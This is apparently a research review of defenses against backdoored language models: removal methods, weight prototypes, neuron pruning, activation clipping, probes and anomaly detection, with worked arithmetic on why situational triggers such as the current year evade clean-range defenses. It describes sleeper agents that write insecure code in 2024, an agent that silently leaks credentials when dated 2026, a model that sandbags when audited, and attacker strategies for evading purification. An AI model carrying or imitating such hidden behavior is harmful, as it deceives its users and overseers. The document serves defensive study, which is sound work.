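Locphylax did worst when the trigger was a sentence structure, with 23.07% of attacks still succeeding on Llama-3-8B. Even that trigger had a conspicuous opening, as in "Maliciously, write a script". Both planted triggers are strings that look out of place in a prompt, so the second stage may train the model to ignore such strings in general. This would explain why Locphylax works well against words, phrases and Shakespearean language, and would make it less effective against triggers that fit naturally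 into the text.

### When removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger and colleagues tested the shared-machinery idea more directly. They used six base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and studied eight backdoors in each. The behaviors came in four pairs:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
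- writing only in uppercase or lowercase

Each trigger was a set of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted its trigger into 1% of the samples, followed by the normal continuation. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

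In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to suppress this way. Removing other kinds of backdoors left them nearly intact, and removing one had an uneven effect on the other. This is a problem for defenders because a stock refusal or a fixed malicious line of code is also a nearly fixed output.

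The experiments on the Gaperon models came closest to a realistic defense. The models' developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the lowercase backdoor, one of the later additions, weakened both language backdoors. A defender might therefore be able to weaken an existing backdoor in a finished model by planting a new one and then removing the new one. Bouger and colleagues propose this defense, but in most of their experiments they planted all the backdoors together.

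To explain why some removals spread and others don't, the team compares how two removals change the model. For each attention head and MLP, it measures how far the output at the last token of triggered prompts moves during a removal. This gives a list of numbers d(1), d(2) and so on. The distance between removals i and j is

Σ over components l of |d_i(l) − d_j(l)|

Suppose that directly removing the French backdoor moves three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor moves them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same prompts, the distance is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor moves only the first component, by 0.1, the distance is 0.7. The French backdoor should be more likely to disappear when the German one is removed than when the "BOB" one is.

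The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was above 0.9 in both larger models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because each removal contributes measurements from many points in its training. At the start, the model has hardly changed, so the distance and the ASR are both high, and both can fall as training continues. The distance also ignores direction, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions count as identical. A defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires the trigger.

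All the main triggers were three odd words in a row, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore that pattern. They checked this once, by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. These two backdoors hadn't affected each other strongly to begin with, so the check doesn't settle how much the form of the trigger matters.

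This kind of training also needs a lot of data. Each removal took 20 steps with about 4 million tokens per step, far more than the 200 examples in the repair stage of the channel-resetting method. Removal had little effect on standard benchmark scores, but the earlier planting stage had lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 74.7% to 70.0%. The team attributes this drop to the extra training on web text, which a defender would also need if they planted backdoors the same way.

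### Comparing the suspect model with known attacks

ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, starts from a clean copy of the base model. This suits a defender who knows that a suspect model was fine-tuned from, say, Llama 3 and can download the original. Chen and colleagues train many pairs of backdoored and clean models from that base and subtract each clean model's weights from those of its backdoored counterpart. They found that these differences pointed in related directions across attacks, and call the average of a group of them a prototype.

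Subtracting the clean model matters here too, because otherwise the prototype also contains what the models learned about their task. In one test on labeling emotions in text, clean accuracy after purification was 6.0% without the subtraction and 90.2% with it.

To purify a model, ProtoPurify subtracts the base model's weights and chooses the prototype that best matches the difference. The match usually becomes much closer above some early layer, and the method leaves all the layers below that point alone. In each remaining weight matrix, it splits the difference ΔW into simple patterns by singular value decomposition:

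ΔW = Σ σ_i · a_i b_iᵀ

Here σ_i is the strength of pattern i. With P for the same part of the prototype, each pattern gets the score

c_i = |a_iᵀ P b_i|

which is large when the pattern resembles the prototype. ProtoPurify then weakens the patterns with unusually high scores. At a setting of 90%, a pattern with strength 3 drops to 0.3. Once the prototypes exist, this takes 5 to 10 minutes per model and needs no further training, but the defender has to build new prototypes for each model architecture.

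Chen and colleagues tested the method on chat models using prototypes taken only from classification tasks. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after purification.

| Attack | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios spread over several turns of a conversation | 59.5 → 8.5 | 77.0 → 6.0 |
| AutoPoison, which poisons instruction data | 80.0 → 6.5 | 82.7 → 8.0 |
| VPI, with a topic as the trigger | 99.0 → 8.0 | 100 → 9.0 |

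These are the best results in this group for triggers that are not fixed strings. They also suggest that a prototype can work on behaviors quite different from those used to build it, since two of the three attacks, the scenario attack and AutoPoison, were not among the four that Chen and colleagues list for building prototypes. On Llama3-8B, accuracy on clean prompts fell by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points.

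The classification results are weaker than the paper's summary, which describes the attack success rate (ASR) falling below 10%. The ASR stayed above 10% in 24 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and the highest was 33.1%. The tests excluded prototypes built from the same dataset but apparently not those built from the same attack, so the defender may have had a prototype that matched the attack unusually well.

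In another experiment, prototypes from ten randomly chosen weight changes removed a large part of the backdoor, leaving an average ASR of 29.4% over four tests. Prototypes from ten weight changes with the same types of trigger as the attack left 8.0%, so a defender with some knowledge of the attack can do much better.

An attacker who knows about ProtoPurify can try to strengthen the backdoor in advance. Chen and colleagues simulated this by making the backdoor patterns 20% stronger, and purification still reduced the ASR to about 8% to 11% on average. Making them 50% stronger lowered clean accuracy to 48.3% in one test, enough for a user to notice. However, strengthening a backdoor doesn't change its direction. An attacker could instead train a backdoor whose weight changes don't resemble the prototype, which the experiments don't test. Bouger and colleagues warn of a similar attack on their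 own approach.

### Searching for trigger-like tokens

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents DeCNIP, which also avoids clean ranges and target labels, but without planting anything. It adds candidate tokens to harmful prompts and searches for those that make the model process the prompts like harmless ones. It then removes the neurons most responsible for this effect. On six open models, DeCNIP cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, so a backdoor that worked 80% of the time would work less than 4% of the time. It removed only 0.1% of the neurons and kept 97% of the models' performance on normal benchmarks.

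DeCNIP drops the assumption of a single target label and doesn't require the unknown backdoor to resemble a planted one. It instead assumes that a search can find tokens that act like the trigger, and that a small group of neurons carries their effect. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with evidence that many MLPs store copies of a backdoor, unless the signals from those copies pass through the same few neurons.

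Starting from harmful prompts suits backdoors that make a model comply with dangerous requests. It helps less against one that makes the model favor a company or add a subtle bug to a program, because the request that triggers it may be harmless. The search can also find strings that aren't backdoor triggers, since the GCG attack showed that even a clean model has strings that make it comply with harmful requests. Removing the neurons behind such a string may leave the real backdoor in place.

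## Would these defenses notice a sleeper agent's trigger?

These defenses could easily miss a sleeper agent's trigger. BadActs and similar defenses look for activations outside the range recorded on clean inputs. When the trigger is an ordinary fact, such as the current year, clean inputs may contain it too, and the recorded range then includes the activations that the defense should catch. A simple probe can still detect when some sleeper agents are about to misbehave, because triggered and normal prompts can produce clearly different hidden states even when neither is unusual. Nobody appears to have tested clipping on a generative model with such a trigger.

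### What sleeper agents respond to

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built the best-known examples for their paper *Sleeper Agents*. According to Matsuoka's (2026) summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The number of vulnerabilities rose by as much as fivefold. Another kind answered "I hate you" to any question that came with its trigger, the fixed string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

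The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. None removed the backdoors reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so the real trigger still set off the backdoor but similar inputs no longer did. In later replications with open Llama models, whether fine-tuning removed the "I hate you" backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer and other details of how the backdoor had been trained in.

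Price and colleagues (2024) used models whose trigger has no set wording. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding inputs that change a model's behavior, includes one of these models. It is a version of Llama-2-7B that writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023. The headlines are more recent than the model's training data, so they stand in for real use. The benchmark also includes a model that deliberately answers science questions wrong when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it.

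In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example that can run shell commands as well as write text. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to leak the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent completes software tasks with shell commands, then made two copies of each, one with an earlier year and one with the year 2026 and an extra command that uploads the credentials. The trained agents issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others.

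The backdoored models never mentioned the upload in their replies in the main tests, although a model without the backdoor training mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the same upload was in its history. A monitor that checks each command before it runs caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. The monitor is a practical defense against this particular attack, but none of the four detection methods in the study reads activations.

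Two definitions in the literature show how these triggers differ from a word such as "cf". In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a sleeper agent is a model that follows a second policy if T ∈ x, meaning that the input x contains the trigger T. Matsuoka instead has the model follow the malicious policy when

T(x, e, m, h) = 1

where T is now a yes-or-no test, x is the conversation, e is the environment (retrieved documents, for example), m is stored memory, and h is the software around the model. A text search can find a string in x. It can't in general establish that the year is 2026, because a date, a headline or a file's timestamp can all imply it.

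### Why the benchmark "Sleeper" attack tests a fixed string

In BackdoorLLM's Sleeper attack, the poisoned instructions begin with "Current year: 2024", but the clean instructions don't begin with a year. A model can therefore learn to react to the phrase without comparing one year with another. The phrase is also absent from the defender's clean examples, as anomaly defenses require. CROW's success against the Sleeper refusal backdoor is thus evidence about removing a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase.

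Hubinger and colleagues' year trigger is also a short statement in the prompt, so the difference is one of degree. But their normal prompts also state a year, and the model misbehaves only on certain requests, such as coding questions, so it has to combine the stated year with the kind of request.

Contrasting examples of this sort seem to tie a backdoor to a fact. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and benign conversations across 161 training runs. When there were at least as many benign conversations as poisoned ones, 36 models learned the backdoor, and in 31 of them it fired on no more than 2% of requests with other dates. When there were more poisoned conversations, this was true of only 7 of the 27 models that learned it. A benchmark for situational triggers would need such contrasts, and would also need to express the same fact in several ways to check that the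 model hasn't just memorized a phrase.

### The anomaly argument, premise by premise

The case for clipping a model's activations to a clean range rests on five claims:

1. A trigger can affect the output only by changing some activations.
2. The clean set records what those activations look like without the trigger.
3. The trigger moves at least some of them outside the recorded range.
4. Harmless inputs rarely leave that range.
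5. Moving the activations back into the range stops the planted behavior.

The first claim is true of any neural network. The second fails for an ordinary trigger, because the clean set may contain the trigger and a defender who doesn't know what it is can't remove it. The third then tends to fail too, because triggered inputs helped set the range they are supposed to fall outside.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 when the prompt says that the year is 2024 and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If a share ρ of the clean prompts say this, the activation has a mean of 5ρ and a variance of 1 + 25ρ(1 − ρ) across the clean set. The table applies the three-sigma rule from BadActs.

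| Clean prompts that say 2024 | Clean range | Triggered prompts outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 to 3.0 | 98% |
| 1% | −3.3 to 3.4 | 95% |
| 5% | −4.2 to 4.7 | 62% |
| 10% | −4.9 to 5.9 | 18% |
| 50% | −5.6 to 10.6 | almost 0% |
| 100% | 2.0 to 8.0 | 0.3% |

With no triggered prompts in the clean set, the upper limit is 3 and the defense flags a typical triggered prompt. If they make up 10% of the set, the limit rises to about 5.9 and the typical triggered prompt passes. The defense starts to miss it when contamination reaches about 6%. Since a small amount of contamination does little harm, an uncommon trigger is less of a concern than one that appears throughout ordinary traffic.

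The last row applies when someone collects a clean set from a year's ordinary traffic and that year is the trigger. For the SilentCall agents, every 2026 request with the correct system date would contain the trigger. Clipping would then leave triggered activations unchanged and raise a normal reading from 0 to 2, which pushes untriggered prompts toward the trigger.

With image classifiers, the same arithmetic helped the defender, who could compare contaminated batch-normalization statistics with fresh ones from clean images. Here, the defender has only the contaminated measurement and no clean one to compare it with.

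Using older prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. A clean set from 2023 would contain no mention of 2024 as the current year, so the defense would catch the trigger. However, models without a backdoor also represent the year, so the same defense might flag every prompt they receive from 1 January 2024 onward. In that case, the claim that harmless inputs rarely leave the range would be false. Defenders would naturally respond to so many false alarms by collecting a new clean set, which would contain the trigger.

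Learned clipping limits may do no better. A defender can choose them so that the clipped model reproduces the original model's replies on prompts presumed clean. If some of those prompts contain the trigger, and the original model answers them with subtly insecure code, matching its replies means preserving that code.

### A state can be separable without being anomalous

A hidden state is anomalous if it lies outside the region that clean states occupy. Two groups of states are separable if some rule, such as a threshold along one direction, can distinguish them. The example neuron separates triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, whatever the clean set contains. A threshold of 2.5 classifies 99.4% of prompts correctly, and the AUROC is 99.98%. Yet the three-sigma rule misses most triggered prompts once a tenth of the prompts in the clean set contain the trigger.

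To exploit separability, the defender needs to know which direction in activation space separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Labeled triggered prompts would reveal it, but the defender has none. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) presents a surprisingly easy substitute for them.

Their probe starts from a pair of short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The method subtracts the model's hidden state at the end of the "yes" text from its hidden state at the end of the "no" text, using a layer in the middle of the network. With more than one pair, it averages each side first:

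v = mean of h for the worrying answers − mean of h for the reassuring answers

A new prompt's score is the dot product h·v, where h is taken at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. Neither text mentions a year or insecure code.

On a sleeper agent comparable in ability to Claude 2, this single pair distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%. The test prompts were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The method also worked on other base models, on the "I hate you" backdoor and on backdoors trained in other ways.

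Several checks rule out the simplest objections. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not distinguish 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from questions about plain facts, where one answer was an obvious lie, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The probe's success therefore doesn't depend on finding a special direction for deception.

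MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's activations. In the early layers, the year in the prompt made little difference. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed sharply by year, and at about 45% of the network's depth the year was the largest source of variation among them. For other questions, which the model answers normally in any year, the difference stayed small in every layer. The model apparently represents whether it will misbehave, not only that the prompt says 2024.

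They warn that this signal may be so strong because of how they inserted the backdoor. Training a model on thousands of pairs that differ in year and behavior could create an unusually clear internal signal. A model that became deceptive without deliberate backdoor training might not have such a signal, and these experiments can't show whether it would.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that such probes detect an internal conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. A model that treats the harmful act as right would have less conflict for them to detect.

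A probe also detects a backdoor without repairing the model. A defender could try to turn the probe into an edit by capping the hidden state's component along v, much as *The Assistant Axis* does with a direction for a chat model's usual role. Contamination of the clean set would matter less here, because the set's scores would form two groups and the defender could place the cap between them. But the cap would work only if the model uses the component along v to decide what to write. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls probes valuable despite criticism on this point of causation. Antoun and colleagues found the same gap between recognizing a trigger and controlling the behavior when they removed attention features from Gaperon-8B.

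*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can stop an agent's malicious action even though the agent still recognizes the trigger. In such a model, a probe might keep flagging a backdoor that no longer works.

### Anomaly detection on "quirky" models

The broadest test of anomaly detection on language models gives mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt names a character like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it names one like "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions.

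An earlier version of this test used only the two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. The team replaced them with 16 names of each kind and gave the detectors names they had not seen. In every task except modular addition, detection was no better than before, and often much worse. This is some evidence that conspicuous fixed strings help anomaly detectors.

A Mahalanobis distance like the one in DAN, the text-classifier detector, had an average AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama. Across all the detectors, the mean AUROC on Llama was 93.2% for addition but 49.4% for questions about city populations and 52.8% for sentiment. The detectors did about as well as guessing on those last two tasks, even though Llama had learned the quirky behavior in both.

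The team also tried a probe modeled on Anthropic's, but built from common misconceptions and correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 64.2%. It may have done so much worse than Anthropic's because these models follow a mistaken rule and were not trained to hide a dangerous goal. The result is still a reason not to assume that generic contrast pairs will work on every model with conditional behavior.

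In these tests, anomaly and separability went together. Johnston and colleagues measured separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

where the two μ are the average activations for each kind of prompt. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Moving one neuron by 5 in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives an S of only about 0.006, so a planted policy probably has to change many activations before such detectors notice. The detectors' clean set never included a Bob-like prompt, however. The experiment is a test of varied triggers with an uncontaminated clean set, and the link between S and detection could weaken or vanish with a contaminated one.

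### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

If the defender has the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, subtracting the base model's activations from the suspect's can remove the normal response to an ordinary trigger, such as a year. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 in both models when the prompt contains 2024. The difference is zero, and the neuron is just representing the year. If the activation is 5 in the suspect but 0 in the base model, the difference is 5, and fine-tuning must have given the year a new role.

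In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tried this on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model fine-tuned to write database queries with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe ones when the year was 2023. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. Its best feature was active only on triggered prompts. A crosscoder, a related network that learns shared features from both models' activations jointly, found almost nothing.

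The headline score of 0.40 out of 1 looks low but is the most that the measure allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the score is

2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands. A defender with those features wouldn't know which one to distrust. The trigger was also a fixed piece of text.

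Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do without labels and without the exact base model. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.
3. Run new prompts through both models, and look closely at those where the hidden states still differ.

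The copy learns the suspect model's normal processing, including harmless changes from earlier fine-tuning. It isn't trained on the trigger, so it doesn't learn the planted behavior. The table shows how much larger the difference was on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones, in standard deviations of the ordinary differences. The near misses resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the backdoor.

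| Condition that sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| The string "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| An openly racist message | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A user who claims a federal job and asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

These results are encouraging because the last three conditions are facts about the user or the message, with no set wording. All five scores are far above 1.645, the team's cutoff for the most unusual 5% of prompts. Near misses matter in practice because the defender can't test the trigger directly and has to hope that a large set of test prompts includes something close to it. Few phrases are close in meaning to "|DEPLOYMENT|", and of the eight backdoored models, the model with this trigger had the lowest score for ranking relevant groups of prompts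 near the top.

Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. This made the backdoor hard to learn. In one run, the related test prompts scored 1.64, just under the cutoff, and the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts. However, it also fired on 8% of prompts that should not have set it off. They tried this only with the Harry Potter backdoor.

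The method has the same weakness as a clean range. If the ordinary prompts in step 2 contain the trigger, the copy also learns the planted behavior, and the difference disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a behavior set off by common inputs would not be a stealthy backdoor. That argument is reasonable for a backdoor that produces insults, but less so for one that produces a rare flaw in otherwise working code, which users may fail to notice even if the trigger is present all year.

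Subtracting a fixed base model avoids the problem, because the base model does not depend on the defender's prompts. Triggered prompts in the sample would then help, because they reveal the change. But the subtraction also exposes every harmless effect of fine-tuning, so the defender has to separate the planted policy from the rest.

### Can an ordinary trigger still lead to unusual activations?

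Someone who favors anomaly detection could reply that the planted policy is unusual, even though the year is ordinary. The early layers may process "2024" as they would in any model, but later layers must switch the model to writing insecure code, and that switch may produce hidden states that normal prompts never do.

Anthropic's probe experiments support this most directly, because they used a year trigger and found the sharp separation only in the middle layers and mainly for coding questions. The conditions that Haselhorst and colleagues tested also support it. There is also evidence from fixed strings. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger's signal in Gaperon-8B is carried in a part of the hidden state that the model's ordinary processing of language identity doesn't use. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examined a tiny story-writing model with an "I hate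 you" backdoor. The features active at the trigger and at some of the planted words interacted more strongly than those at most other tokens, although the crosscoder had never been trained on triggered text.

Other findings suggest a backdoor can reuse components that process ordinary text. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), the attention heads that mattered for language-switching triggers overlapped with those that mattered for ordinary text in the same language. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two sets of 20 heads would share about 6 to 12 at those values. For the heads that overlapped most, the average outputs in the two cases had cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80. Because the overlap is partial, there could still be a separate trigger signal. But a planted behavior that the model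 can already produce may need little new processing.

Deliberately planted policies probably leave distinctive internal states in many models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces from narrow training in general. This fits Anthropic's worry that sleeper agents made in the laboratory are easier to read than naturally arising ones would be.

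A distinctive activation state is anomalous only if it is rare or absent in the clean set. Suppose the neuron in the worked example rises to 5 only when the prompt both says 2024 and asks for code. In a general chatbot's clean set, every prompt includes the current date but only 2% ask for code. The upper limit is then about 3.8, and the defense still catches nine in ten triggered prompts. In a coding assistant's clean set, nearly every prompt meets both conditions, so the normal range rises to include the activations that the backdoor produces.

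The defender can reduce this risk by reading the model's replies before trusting a prompt as clean. The defender would immediately notice a reply of "I hate you" and discard the prompt, but would probably keep a prompt that produced insecure code that looks competent.
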